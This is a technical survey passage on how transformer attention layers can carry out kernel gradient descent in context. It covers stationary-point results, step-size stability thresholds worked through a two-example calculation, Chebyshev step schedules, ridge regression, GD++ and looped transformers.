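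The optimality result also holds for Gaussian processes with this combined kernel. The matrices G_s let different heads handle different parts of the input, and the heads' output weights can set how much each kernel contributes.

Cheng and colleagues tested a network with one linear and one exponential head on prompts of 14 examples. It matched a network with a single linear head on linear data and one with a single exponential head on exponential data. On data from a kernel that was linear in the first two coordinates and exponential in the other three, it beat both single-head networks. They trained the network separately on each kind of data, so the choice between kernels happened during training, and the experiment does not test whether a trained network can choose a kernel from the examples in its prompt.

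### What the theorems say about training

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist. To connect these constructions with training, Cheng and colleagues looked for stationary points, which are weights where the gradient of the training loss is zero, so training would stop.

The theorems assume inputs of the form x_i = Sξ_i, where the distribution of the ξ_i does not change under rotation and S is a fixed symmetric matrix that stretches some directions more than others. They also assume that the covariance of the outputs stays the same when all the ξ_i rotate together. The attention function must depend on the inputs only through their inner products, as linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax attention do.

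The first theorem also requires every layer to leave the inputs unchanged. It concerns networks in which the parts of W_K and W_Q that act on the inputs are multiples of S^-1 in every layer. Such a network undoes the stretching before it compares inputs. If the attention function is a kernel, each layer of the network takes a functional gradient step.

The proof starts with weights in this family and lets them follow the gradient of the loss within that family. Because the data look the same after a rotation, a small change to W_K or W_Q in any direction affects the loss exactly as much as the part of the change that stays inside the family. The loss therefore falls at least as fast as the squared length of the full gradient. Since the loss cannot go below zero, the gradient must become arbitrarily small along the way.

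This result is weaker than a proof that training learns gradient descent. The theorem guarantees only that the gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere in the family. A linear-attention network whose weights are all zero meets that condition, although it always predicts zero. The proof also shows that the loss never rises along the path, so a path that starts from a good gradient descent construction leads to almost stationary weights that are at least as good. Those weights could still be a saddle point, where some further change would lower the loss. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether the weights are globally optimal and whether training converges to them. Zhang and colleagues had already proved convergence to a global optimum for a single linear layer with suitable starting weights.

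The theorem also does not fix the multiple of S^-1 in each layer. Changing this multiple only changes the step size in linear attention, but in exponential attention it changes the bandwidth, so successive layers could take gradient steps with different kernels.

Experiments address some of what the theorem leaves open. Cheng and colleagues trained three-layer networks from random weights on prompts of 30 examples, with inputs stretched by a factor of 1.5 in one direction and halved in another. After removing the effect of this stretching, they measured how far each layer's key-query product was from a multiple of the identity. For most combinations of data and attention, the distance shrank towards zero during training. In two combinations, some of the matrices levelled off at a relative distance of about 0.2, and the researchers could not tell whether training had stalled or had found a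 different stationary point.

Ordinary attention layers can also change the inputs, and the second theorem allows for this. In its family of weights, each layer takes a functional gradient step and also adds to every input a multiple of the attention-weighted sum of the example inputs. Trained networks mostly approached this form and often changed the inputs. Networks trained without the restriction to fixed inputs therefore depart from plain functional gradient descent, because the inputs move between steps and the kernel matrix changes with them. For linear attention, these changes are known to speed up convergence by lowering the condition number. Cheng and colleagues offer no interpretation for the nonlinear case.

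Undoing a stretch is a mild form of adapting the kernel. Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, tested a stronger form, in which the network must learn which input directions are irrelevant. The inputs had five dimensions, but only two directions affected the function values, and these were the same in every prompt. After training the network on such nonlinear functions, they compared the last layer's attention scores with several kernels on prompts of 16 examples. A Gaussian kernel that measured distance only along the two relevant directions had an average correlation of 0.76 with the scores, compared with 0.39 for a Gaussian kernel that used all five dimensions.

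The comparison was less clear on linear functions. The matching linear kernel reached a correlation of 0.66 and the two-direction Gaussian 0.64, each with a standard deviation of about 0.25 across prompts. Both restricted kernels did better than their unrestricted versions, so the attention scores reflect the relevant directions more clearly than the exact shape of the kernel. The Gaussian predictor here is also a kernel smoother, which does not correct residuals, so these correlations are evidence that training adapts the kernel but only weak evidence on whether the layers perform gradient descent with it.

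### Categories instead of numbers

Language models predict words, so their outputs are categories. For such outputs, a model usually computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which is separate from the softmax in attention. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In a gradient step on this loss, an example's residual is its label vector (1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere) minus the predicted probabilities.

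When all class scores start at zero, the first gradient step needs only a kernel-weighted sum of the labels. All classes then have equal probability, so subtracting the probabilities shifts every class score by the same amount, which does not change the softmax output. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) uses this to show that one kernel attention layer can take a gradient step on cross-entropy loss. When the input vectors have unit length, a softmax attention layer takes the same kind of step with a Gaussian kernel, but the step size is smaller when many examples lie close to the query.

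Researchers trained single attention layers on 100 labelled points on a sphere, divided into five classes in a new way for each prompt. The softmax layers mostly behaved like the constructed gradient descent step, and training adjusted the kernel's width to the task. In some runs, the layer instead attended to the examples farthest from the query and ruled out their classes.

Comparing the full softmax layer with two restricted versions separated the effects of the kernel's width and the variable step size. In this task, accuracy depended mostly on the width. When the width was fixed at a value poorly suited to the task, the variable step size helped little. With the best width and a constant step size, accuracy was essentially the same as for the full layer, but the loss was higher because the predictions were less confident.

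Further steps are harder. With numerical outputs, the residual is the output minus f(x_i), so a layer can update it by subtraction. With categories, the predicted probabilities are a nonlinear function of the scores, and each layer would have to recompute them. Wang, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, solve this with a purpose-built architecture. They represent each class c by a learned vector v_c, called its embedding, and use v_c·f(x) as the score of class c, where f(x) is now a vector. The functional gradient step becomes

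f(x) ← f(x) + (η/n) Σ_i (v_{y_i} − E_i) k(x_i, x),

where E_i is the average of all the class embeddings, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives to each class at x_i. For numerical outputs with Gaussian noise, E_i would simply be f(x_i), and the earlier update would return.

Each example's token stores x_i, f(x_i), E_i and the embedding of the example's label. One attention head computes the gradient step and adds it to f(x_i). A second head, with a kernel so narrow that each token attends only to itself, erases the old E_i. A further layer then computes the new E_i by cross-attention, in which the tokens attend to a separate list of vectors, here the class embeddings. The query is f(x_i) and the class embeddings are both keys and values, so the softmax weights equal the class probabilities and the output equals the new E_i. Each block of these layers performs one exact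 gradient step. Wang and colleagues extend the stationary-point analysis to this architecture, including versions with softmax attention.

They applied it to photographs from categories absent from training and to children's stories. On the stories, networks with weights restricted to the gradient descent form used far fewer parameters than a comparable transformer and produced text of similar quality, as scored by the language model GPT-4o. A single block was often almost as good as several, so these tests give little support to the idea that language generation needs many gradient steps. In the story model's gradient step, the inputs x_i were codes for word positions, so the kernel compared the positions of words rather than their meanings. Because the restricted networks perform gradient descent by design, their success shows that the procedure can generate simple stories, but it is not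 evidence that ordinary language models use it. Most ordinary language models also have no cross-attention to class embeddings, although an MLP could in principle replace it, because E_i depends only on numbers already in the example's own token.

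## Why the updates converge, and when they diverge: a two-example calculation

A stack of identical kernel attention layers approaches kernel interpolation only if the step size η suits the prompt. Two examples are enough to show what can happen. Let their outputs be 1 and 0 and their similarity to each other 0.6, and let the query have similarity 0.9 to the first and 0.6 to the second. Every input has similarity 1 to itself. Then

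K = [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1],  y = (1, 0),  k_x = (0.9, 0.6).

Solving Kα = y gives the coefficients 1.5625 and −0.9375, so kernel interpolation predicts 0.9 × 1.5625 − 0.6 × 0.9375 = 0.84375.

With η = 1, the first layer adds a bump of height 1 at the first example, which makes the prediction 0.9 and leaves residuals of 0 and −0.6. The second layer adds a bump of height −0.6 at the second example, which lowers the prediction to 0.54 and leaves residuals of 0.36 and 0. These are the original residuals multiplied by 0.36, so the pattern repeats on a smaller scale. The table continues the calculation and adds two larger step sizes.

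| Layers | η = 1 | η = 1.25 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.125 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.281 | −0.135 |
| 3 | 0.864 | 1.266 | 2.106 |
| 4 | 0.734 | 0.352 | −0.967 |
| 10 | 0.839 | 0.375 | −12.7 |
| 11 | 0.844 | 1.312 | 19.8 |

With η = 1 the predictions settle at 0.84375. With η = 1.25 they eventually alternate between about 0.375 and 1.3125, and with η = 1.5 the swings grow without limit.

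### Where the limit comes from

Let r_l be the list of residuals at the examples after l layers, so that r_0 = y. Each layer lowers the residual at example j by η Σ_i k(x_i, x_j) r_i. For all the examples at once, this is

r_{l+1} = (I − ηK) r_l.

Because K is symmetric, it has n perpendicular eigenvectors u_1, …, u_n of length one. Multiplying u_i by K only rescales it, by the eigenvalue λ_i. We can therefore split the outputs into components along these directions and follow each component separately. A layer multiplies the component along u_i by 1 − ηλ_i, which gives

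r_l = Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^l (u_i·y) u_i.

Suppose for now that all the eigenvalues are positive. A component dies out when its factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, which means 0 < η < 2/λ_i. The largest eigenvalue sets the tightest limit, so all the residuals vanish, whatever the outputs, when

0 < η < 2/λ_max.

A fixed step outside this range fails for some outputs. If η is at or above the stability threshold 2/λ_max and y is an eigenvector for λ_max, every layer multiplies the residuals by a number no greater than −1, so they never shrink. The University of Waterloo's *CS475 Lecture21* has a short proof in both directions. *Iterative Methods for Solving Linear Systems*, a textbook chapter by Ryaben'kii and Tsynkov (2006), proves more generally that if each step multiplies the error by a fixed matrix B, the error vanishes from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of B have magnitude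 below one.

It remains to show what the predictions converge to. The coefficients of the bumps after L layers are

α_L = η (r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{L−1}).

Since ηK r_l = r_l − r_{l+1}, multiplying this sum by K makes all the terms cancel except the first and the last, leaving Kα_L = y − r_L. The prediction is therefore

f_L(x) = k_x^T K^-1 (y − r_L).

After L layers, the stack exactly interpolates y - r_L, the part of the outputs it has fitted so far. As the residual r_L goes to zero, the prediction for every query approaches k_x^T K^-1 y.

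In the example, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The threshold is 2/1.6 = 1.25. Half of y lies along each direction, since (1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1), and the prediction becomes

f_L(x) = 0.46875 (1 − (1 − 1.6η)^L) + 0.375 (1 − (1 − 0.4η)^L).

This formula gives every number in the table. With η = 1.25, the two factors are −1 and 0.5, so the first term jumps between 0 and 0.9375 while the second settles at 0.375. With η = 1.5, the factors are −1.4 and 0.4. The layers still fit the difference between the two outputs, faster than before, but they overshoot what the two outputs have in common by more with each layer.

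In terms of the coefficients, the update is α ← α + η(y − Kα), which numerical analysts call Richardson iteration (Richardson, 1911). Ryaben'kii and Tsynkov point out that the method never needs to store or invert the matrix K. Each step needs only the product Kα, which a kernel attention layer computes.

Keeping η below the threshold guarantees convergence for all outputs, but particular outputs may allow a larger η. If the example outputs were 1 and −1, they would lie entirely along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.4, and any η below 5 would work in exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding errors would add a small component along (1, 1), which would grow if η were above the threshold.

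The threshold also depends on the prompt, whereas η is part of the trained weights. A stack with η = 1.2 converges on the prompt above. If the two examples had similarity 0.8 instead of 0.6, the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, would be 1.8 and the threshold 1.11, so the same stack would diverge. Longer prompts usually have a larger λ_max, so they are more likely to make the stack diverge.

The sixth version of the preprint by Cheng and colleagues misstates the step-size condition in its proof that matching the kernel to the data gives the optimal prediction. The proof requires a step size below ‖K‖, which equals λ_max for a kernel matrix, but the correct bound is 2/‖K‖. In the example, ‖K‖ is 1.6, so η = 1.5 meets the printed condition, yet the updates diverge. The result still holds because it only requires that some small enough step size exists.

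### The best fixed step

Below the threshold, the speed of convergence depends on the factor with the largest magnitude. A small η leaves the factor for the smallest eigenvalue close to 1, and an η near the threshold puts the factor for the largest eigenvalue close to −1. Ryaben'kii and Tsynkov plot both magnitudes against the step size, and the best step is at the point where the two curves cross. Setting 1 − ηλ_min equal to −(1 − ηλ_max) gives

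η = 2/(λ_max + λ_min),

and the largest factor is then

(κ − 1)/(κ + 1),

where κ = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number. Scaling all the similarities up or down changes the best step but not this rate. The lecture notes by Gleich (2023), *Condition Numbers and Convergence*, treat the condition number as the quantity that sets the speed of several simple iterative methods, including Richardson iteration.

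In the example, κ = 4, the best step is 1, and the factor is 0.6. Fourteen layers reduce the residuals to a thousandth of their original size. A smaller step of 0.5 gives factors of 0.2 and 0.8, so the predictions rise towards the limit without overshooting, but the error after 10 layers is still 0.04, compared with 0.005 for η = 1.

Convergence is much slower when two examples are nearly identical. With similarity 0.98, the eigenvalues are 1.98 and 0.02, so κ = 99. The best fixed step is again 1, and each layer then shrinks the error by only 2%, both in the average of the two outputs and in their difference. Reducing the error to a thousandth of its initial size takes 342 layers. A step of 0.5 fits the average almost at once, but it removes only 1% of the error in the difference per layer. A real transformer has far fewer than 342 layers, so a stack of identical layers would leave much of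 the difference unfitted.

### Ridge regression and the spread of the prediction

Interpolation is the wrong target when the outputs are noisy. Ridge regression replaces K with K + λI, which adds λ to every eigenvalue. (Below, λ without a subscript is always the ridge parameter.) The argument about the eigenvalues still applies, and the stability threshold becomes

2/(λ_max + λ).

With λ = 0.2, the eigenvalues in the example rise to 1.8 and 0.6, and the prediction converges to 2/3 instead of 0.84375. The step-size threshold drops from 1.25 to 1.11, so the iteration would converge with a step size of 1.2 without the ridge term but diverge with it. Regularisation also speeds up convergence when the step is well chosen, because the condition number falls from 4 to 3. The best fixed step is now 0.83, at which each layer at least halves the error.

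A layer also needs some extra machinery to compute this. In function form, the ridge update is

f(x) ← (1 − ηλ) f(x) + η Σ_i k(x_i, x) (y_i − f(x_i)).

Each layer shrinks the current function slightly before adding the new bumps, but it must leave the outputs y_i unchanged. Earlier constructions store only the residual y_i − f(x_i) in a single output slot, so shrinking that slot would shrink both y_i and f(x_i). Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, store y_i and f(x_i) in separate slots. Attention computes the sum, and an additional linear connection within each token applies the shrinkage.

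Their construction uses the same iteration to find out how uncertain the prediction is. For a Gaussian process with noise variance σ², the variance of a new noisy output at the query is

k(x, x) + σ² − k_x^T (K + σ²I)^-1 k_x.

The last term is the ridge prediction with the similarities k_x in place of the outputs y. The network can therefore run a second copy of the iteration in another slot, with the same threshold and rate. If the noise variance in the example is 0.2, the mean converges to 2/3 and the variance to 1 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.5.

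For a fixed step below 1/(λ_max + λ), Kang and colleagues also bound the prediction error. Each additional layer multiplies the bound by exp(−η(λ_min + λ)), which is less than 1, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The eigenvalues depend on the prompt, so the same weights may need many more layers on a different prompt.

### When K has no inverse

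So far K has had an inverse, but it has none when two examples share the same input, or when a linear kernel has more examples than input dimensions. K then has an eigenvalue of zero. Each layer multiplies the component of the residuals along the corresponding eigenvector by a factor of 1, so that component never changes.

If two examples have the same input but outputs 1 and 0, no function can fit both. All four entries of K are 1, and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. With η below 1, the residuals approach ½ and −½, so the prediction at the shared input approaches ½, the average of the two outputs. The prediction for a query with similarity 0.9 to this input approaches 0.45.

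The coefficients α, however, diverge. At every layer they change by η times the residuals, so the first eventually grows by η/2 per layer and the second falls by the same amount, without limit. The fitted function is unaffected because the two bumps have the same centre and these changes cancel. The same cancellation occurs for any kernel matrix with an eigenvalue of zero. If Kδ = 0, the function Σ_i δ_i k(·, x_i) has squared norm δ^T K δ = 0, so it is zero everywhere. Kang and colleagues use this argument to show that such directions do not affect the ridge prediction. The growing coefficients do not affect the transformer either, since its tokens store residuals rather than coefficients.

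In general, the limit is the function with the smallest norm among all those that minimise the squared error on the examples. It equals k_x^T K^+ y, where the pseudoinverse K^+ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of K and leaves the zero eigenvalues at zero. Gradient descent reaches this solution because it starts from zero and adds only multiples of the kernel functions centred at the examples. With the linear kernel, this gives ordinary least squares when there are more examples than dimensions, and the shortest weight vector that fits the data when there are fewer. The threshold is still 2/λ_max, but the rate now depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

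### Stopping early

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and usually stops before the iteration has converged. With noisy outputs this can be an advantage. Interpolation divides the component of the outputs along u_i by λ_i, so noise along a direction with a small eigenvalue can produce very large coefficients. In the example, interpolation multiplies noise along (1, −1) by 2.5. After L layers, the iteration has multiplied that component by

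(1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^L)/λ_i,

which cannot exceed ηL as long as η is no larger than the threshold. Ridge regression multiplies it by 1/(λ_i + λ), which cannot exceed 1/λ. The number 1/(ηL) therefore plays roughly the part of λ, and each additional layer weakens the regularisation.

The two methods treat the directions in between differently. Three layers with η = 0.5 complete 99% of the fit along (1, 1) and 49% along (1, −1), while ridge regression with λ = 0.4 completes 80% and 50%. Early stopping thus distinguishes more sharply between the direction the examples determine well and the one they determine poorly. It shrinks the fit in every direction only if η is below 1/λ_max, half the threshold for convergence. With η = 1, a single layer overshoots along (1, 1) by 60%.

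Yan and colleagues found a possible sign of early stopping in trained networks. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers on Gaussian-process prompts with output noise of standard deviation 0.05, then changed the noise level in the test prompts. They divided each layer's prediction error by the error of exact ridge regression with λ fixed at the training noise variance, measuring both errors against the noiseless function. In the late layers, this ratio was above 1 when the test noise was low and below 1 when it was high.

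They suggest that the limited depth acts as extra regularisation, which hurts when the outputs are nearly clean and helps when they are noisy. The pattern fits this explanation, but any network that smooths somewhat more than the ridge formula would produce the same pattern, even one that does not work by repeated correction.

### Different steps in different layers

The threshold applies to a layer that repeats. The layers of an ordinary transformer have separate weights, so each can have its own step size, and the residuals after L layers are then

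r_L = (I − η_L K) ⋯ (I − η_2 K)(I − η_1 K) y.

The layers multiply the component along u_i by the product of their factors. The component can still shrink when one factor is far outside the range from −1 to 1, as long as the other factors are small enough to offset it.

Two layers with steps of 0.625 and 2.5 solve the example exactly, although 2.5 is twice the threshold. The first step, 1/1.6, removes the residual's component along (1, 1), leaving residuals of 0.375 and −0.375 and a prediction of 0.5625. These residuals lie along (1, −1), so the second step, 1/0.4, removes them completely. It adds 2.5 × (0.9 × 0.375 − 0.6 × 0.375) = 0.28125 to the prediction, bringing it to 0.84375. The second step would multiply any remaining component along (1, 1) by −3, but the first step has already reduced that component to zero.

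The order of the steps changes the intermediate values but not the exact result. Taking the large step first sends the prediction to 2.25 and makes both residuals −1.5 before the small step corrects them. Taking it last keeps the numbers small, but the final layer then triples any error that the first layer has left along (1, 1). A trained network that carries out its steps only approximately would have to balance the risk of large intermediate values against the risk of amplifying earlier errors.

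The same method solves any kernel system in as many layers as K has distinct nonzero eigenvalues, with one step of size 1/λ_i for each. But the weights stay fixed while the eigenvalues change from prompt to prompt. If the similarity between the two examples were 0.7 instead of 0.6, the steps 0.625 and 2.5 would leave about 20% of the residuals, which is still better than the 49% left by two layers with η = 1.

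A more realistic aim is to choose step sizes that work reasonably well for all eigenvalues between two bounds a and b. The residuals after L layers are a polynomial in K applied to y. This polynomial has degree L and equals 1 at zero, and choosing the step sizes means choosing its roots. According to a review, *Richardson's iteration for nonsymmetric matrices* poses this choice as a min-max problem, in which the goal is to find the polynomial whose largest magnitude over the possible eigenvalues is as small as possible.

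For eigenvalues between two positive bounds, the solution is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, a classical function that oscillates evenly within its range. The steps are

η_j = 1 / ( (a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2) cos((2j − 1)π/2L) ),  for j = 1, …, L.

With a = 0.4, b = 1.6 and two layers, the two step sizes are about 0.70 and 1.74, and the larger one is again above the threshold. Together they reduce every component to at most 22% of its original size, for any eigenvalues between a and b. Two layers with the best fixed step only guarantee a reduction to 36%.

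The advantage of a Chebyshev schedule over the best fixed step grows with the condition number κ = b/a. When κ = 99, reducing the residuals to a thousandth of their initial size takes 342 layers with the best fixed step and 38 with a Chebyshev schedule. For large κ, the required depth grows in proportion to κ with the fixed step, but only to √κ with the Chebyshev schedule.

Ryaben'kii and Tsynkov give another form of the Chebyshev method that doesn't require choosing the final depth in advance. Its first step is a Richardson step of size 2/(a + b), and each later step combines a new Richardson step with the two most recent approximations. A transformer would need an extra slot in every token to store the previous approximation. In the example, both forms predict 0.659 after two layers, compared with 0.54 for the fixed step η = 1.

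The steps can vary safely even when the smallest eigenvalue is unknown. Kang and colleagues prove that the ridge iteration converges if all the steps stay below a fixed number smaller than the threshold and their sum is infinite. The second condition rules out steps that shrink too quickly. With steps of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, the component along (1, −1) in the example would never shrink by more than about 35%, even with infinitely many layers.

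These calculations affect how one should read the weights of a trained network. A layer with a step size above the threshold may be part of a good schedule, so one cannot judge it without the layers around it. In a looped transformer, which applies one block many times with the same weights, the step size cannot vary from one pass to the next. Even there, the relevant quantity is the product over the whole block. A block of two layers with steps 0.625 and 2.5 multiplies each component by

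(1 − 0.625λ_i)(1 − 2.5λ_i),

and this product stays between −1 and 1 for every eigenvalue between 0 and 2. The block can repeat forever on such a prompt and converge, whereas a layer with η = 2.5 on its own would diverge if any eigenvalue exceeded 0.8.

### Similarities that are not kernels

A kernel matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and the convergence proof depends on this. If a symmetric similarity function gives a matrix with both positive and negative eigenvalues, no fixed step size makes the updates converge for all outputs. With a positive η, the factor 1 − ηλ_i is larger than 1 for each negative eigenvalue, and with a negative η it is larger than 1 for each positive one. Any error along the corresponding eigenvectors grows with each update, and a smaller step only slows this growth.

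ReLU attention, which replaces negative inner products with zero, can produce a matrix with a negative eigenvalue from only four examples. Suppose the inputs are unit vectors in a plane, at angles of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Neighbours have inner product 0.707, and vectors two places apart have inner product 0. The first and last have inner product −0.707, which ReLU changes to zero, leaving the other entries the same. The matrix of plain inner products has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0. After the change, the eigenvalues are about 2.14, 1.44, 0.56 and −0.14.

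The eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.14 alternates in sign from one example to the next. If the outputs contain any of this alternating pattern, each layer with η = 0.5 increases that part of the residuals by 7%, and 12 layers more than double it. The growth is slow enough that a shallow network can still make useful predictions, but adding layers eventually makes the fit worse. A ridge term larger than 0.144 would make all the eigenvalues positive, so the updates would again converge for small enough step sizes, but the fit would no longer be exact.

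Varying the steps also gets round the obstacle. If a layer with step η follows a layer with step −η, the pair multiplies each component by

(1 + ηλ_i)(1 − ηλ_i) = 1 − η²λ_i².

The sign of the eigenvalue no longer matters. Repeating the pair converges whenever the matrix is invertible and η is below √2 divided by the largest eigenvalue magnitude. However, the pair squares the condition number, so convergence can be very slow. In the four-example prompt, the largest magnitude is 15 times the smallest, so the squared condition number is about 220.

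The limit fits every example, but it keeps the eigenvalues' original signs. The optimal predictor for Cheng and colleagues' ReLU data uses the eigenvalues' absolute values, so even a convergent schedule would not in general eliminate the gap they found.

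## Applying a trained layer again and again

If a trained attention layer performs one step of gradient descent, applying it again should continue the descent. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this with the linear attention layer they had trained on prompts of 10 examples in 10 dimensions. They fed the layer's output back into it many times and did the same with their control, gradient descent tuned for a single step, but both quickly diverged.

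They then lowered the step size after training by multiplying every update by a constant. With a constant of 0.75, both procedures reduced the loss steadily over 50 applications, and their loss curves matched. The match is weak evidence about the mechanism, since two layers with nearly the same weights should behave alike however often they are applied. The divergence is more informative because it means the step size learned in training worked well for one application but was too large to repeat.

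### Why the best single step is too large

Let X be the matrix whose columns are the example inputs, and let S = XX^T/n. For the inner-product kernel, S and K/n have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the stability threshold for η is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of S. Write λ_i for the eigenvalues of S. One step from zero leaves a fraction (1 − ηλ_i)² of the squared error along the i-th eigenvector. Minimising the sum of these fractions, averaged over all prompts, gives

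η = E[tr S] / E[tr S²],

where E is the average over prompts and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues.

In this experiment each input entry is uniform between −1 and 1, so its square averages 1/3 and its fourth power averages 1/5. This gives E[tr S] = 10/3. The trace of S² is the sum of (x_i·x_j)² over all 100 pairs of examples, divided by 100. The 10 pairs of an example with itself contribute 12 each on average, and the other 90 contribute 10/9 each, so E[tr S²] = 2.2. The best step size for a single update is therefore about 1.52, and repeating the update with that step size diverges on any prompt where S has an eigenvalue above 1.32.

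Some prompts exceed this limit. Von Oswald and colleagues report that the largest eigenvalue of XX^T in 10,000 prompts of 10 examples is 4.6. This is consistent with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, because the average eigenvalue of XX^T on the wider range is already 3.3. Converted to the wider range, the reported value corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1.84 for S.

A few such prompts are enough to make the average loss explode. If the largest eigenvalue is 1.5, one step multiplies the squared error along its eigenvector by 1.6. Faster progress in other directions can outweigh this modest increase, but twenty steps multiply the squared error by more than 15,000. Damping by 0.75 raises the limit to 1.76, and very few prompts exceed it. On the most extreme of the 10,000 prompts, the damped update would still diverge, but the error would grow by only 9% per application.

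Using as many examples as dimensions makes the problem about as bad as it can be. For standard normal inputs, the best single step is n/(n + d + 1), so the limit on the largest eigenvalue is 2(n + d + 1)/n. In large prompts that eigenvalue approaches (1 + √(d/n))². The limit is higher by

(1 − √(d/n))² + 2/n,

which almost vanishes when n = d and leaves more room when examples outnumber dimensions.

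The limit of 1.32 also explains why the trained layer and gradient descent both did badly on wider inputs. Doubling the width of the inputs quadruples every eigenvalue of S, so the average eigenvalue rises from 1/3 to 4/3, just above the limit.

The same problem affected training. Von Oswald and colleagues found training unstable with more than two layers, and they suspected that well-tuned gradient descent was already close to divergence on their prompts. They stabilised training by clipping all token values to between −10 and 10 after every layer, in both the transformers and the gradient descent controls. Clipping also caps the loss, so where a deep model's loss levels off on very wide inputs, it does so because of the clipping, and this is not evidence of robustness.

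### Transforming the inputs as well

A layer trained to run twice in a row did better than two steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues traced the advantage to the input entries of the tokens, which the original construction leaves alone. The trained layer also replaces every input x_j, including the query, with

(I − γXX^T) x_j,

where γ is one more number stored in the weights. They call the combined procedure GD++. A single attention head can do both jobs if its value matrix passes on the inputs along with the outputs.

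The regression problem keeps its solution, because the same matrix multiplies the examples and the query. What changes is how hard the problem is. If λ now stands for an eigenvalue of XX^T, without the division by n, the transformation replaces it with

λ(1 − γλ)².

If γ = 0.1 and all eigenvalues lie between 1 and 6, GD++ maps 1 to 0.81 and 6 to 0.96. The largest possible new value is 1.48, from λ = 3.3, so the condition number falls from 6 to about 1.8. After two layers, gradient descent with the best fixed step leaves at most 51% of any error, a two-step Chebyshev schedule leaves at most 34%, and GD++ with a first step of 0.29 and a second of 0.87 leaves at most 21%.

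The transformation nearly erases an eigenvalue close to 1/γ, so later layers can hardly fit the corresponding direction, and it enlarges any eigenvalue above 2/γ. In the trained two-pass models, γ was 0.179 for prompts of 10 examples, 0.099 for 25, 0.056 for 50 and 0.029 for 100. In each case, 1/γ was larger than the largest eigenvalue in 10,000 prompts. For 25 examples, the condition numbers worsened rapidly once γ passed 0.1, just above the trained value. Like η, γ therefore suits prompts of one length and scale.

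Repeating a GD++ layer indefinitely would differ from repeating a plain gradient step because each pass shrinks every eigenvalue that is below 2/γ. After a large number of passes k, these eigenvalues are all close to 1/(2γk). A step that was too large at first therefore becomes stable, but progress slows. The remaining error eventually falls as a power of k instead of by a constant factor per pass.

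Deeper models also behaved like GD++. Five layers with separate weights brought the loss close to zero, and GD++ needed a separate η and γ for each layer to match them. One layer applied ten times also matched GD++ but performed worse than the five separate layers, which is evidence that varying the steps helps. Deep models with separate weights matched GD++ less closely. They departed from it far outside the training range, and averaging their weights with the constructed ones raised the loss. Each pass triples the degree of the polynomial in XX^T that the network computes, a rate more typical of Newton's method than of gradient descent.

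### Steps that only work together

Ahn and colleagues studied what training should find in stacks of linear attention layers, each with its own preconditioner A_l. For layers that leave the inputs unchanged, they prove a result like the stationary-point theorem of Cheng and colleagues, with A_l = a_l C^-1, where C is the input covariance and a_l is a step size. If the layers may also transform the inputs, a similar result holds for GD++ with this preconditioner. For two layers with fixed inputs, standard normal data and symmetric preconditioners, they prove the stronger result that a pair of diagonal matrices achieves the lowest possible loss.

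They also trained a three-layer stack on prompts of 20 examples in five dimensions, where the variance differed between directions. Each learned preconditioner was very close to a multiple of C^-1, with step sizes of 0.69, 0.42 and 1.71. The last step is far too large to repeat, because the repeated updates diverge if any eigenvalue exceeds 1.17. Once the preconditioner has undone the covariance, large prompts with this ratio of examples to dimensions have eigenvalues between 0.25 and 2.25.

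Together, the three steps remove the error completely at eigenvalues of 0.58, 1.45 and 2.38, which are spread over the range much as a Chebyshev schedule would spread them. Repeating the whole three-layer block would reduce the error further, because the product of its factors stays between −1 and 1 for all eigenvalues up to about 2.95.

In a second experiment, with 10 examples, the layers could transform the inputs, and the learned steps grew from the first layer to the last. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the better condition number of the later problems. The eigenvalues also shrink from layer to layer, so a later layer needs a larger step to have the same effect.

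### Training one layer to run in a loop

In a looped transformer the same weights have to serve every pass. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, analyse one linear attention layer applied L times, with inputs that stay fixed. The inputs have covariance C, w has covariance C^-1, and there is no noise. If the layer performs gradient descent with preconditioner A, its expected loss is

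E[ tr (I − A^(1/2) S A^(1/2))^(2L) ].

The exponent combines the L passes with the squaring of the error.

They prove that the best loop performs exactly L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with A close to C^-1 when the prompts are long. The layer's weights that could mix the inputs directly into the output slot are zero at the optimum.

Ahn and colleagues had shown that the training loss has good stationary points but had not ruled out bad ones. A second theorem by Gatmiry and colleagues shows that, for C = I, the gradient cannot be small while the loss is large. Very long prompts illustrate the form of their bound, because S is then close to the identity. If A = aI, the loss is then proportional to (1 − a)^(2L) and its squared slope to (1 − a)^(4L−2), which is the loss raised to the power (2L − 1)/L. Gradient flow therefore keeps moving until the loss is near its minimum, although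 the slope flattens sooner with more loops. In their experiments, training also took longer with more loops.

The "long prompts" in these theorems are extremely long. For two loops in five dimensions, the first theorem requires about 41 million examples per prompt. Its bound guarantees that A lies between zero and twice C^-1 only when each prompt has more than roughly 2.7 trillion examples.

The experiments used far shorter prompts, and A still approached the identity, even with fewer examples than dimensions. This can be true only up to a scale factor. For two loops and 20 examples in 10 dimensions, working out the averages in the loss formula shows that the loss is lowest when A is about 0.63 times the identity, and four times as high when A = I. Gatmiry and colleagues probably reported convergence to the identity itself because they used code from Ahn and colleagues that ignores scale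 when measuring distance.

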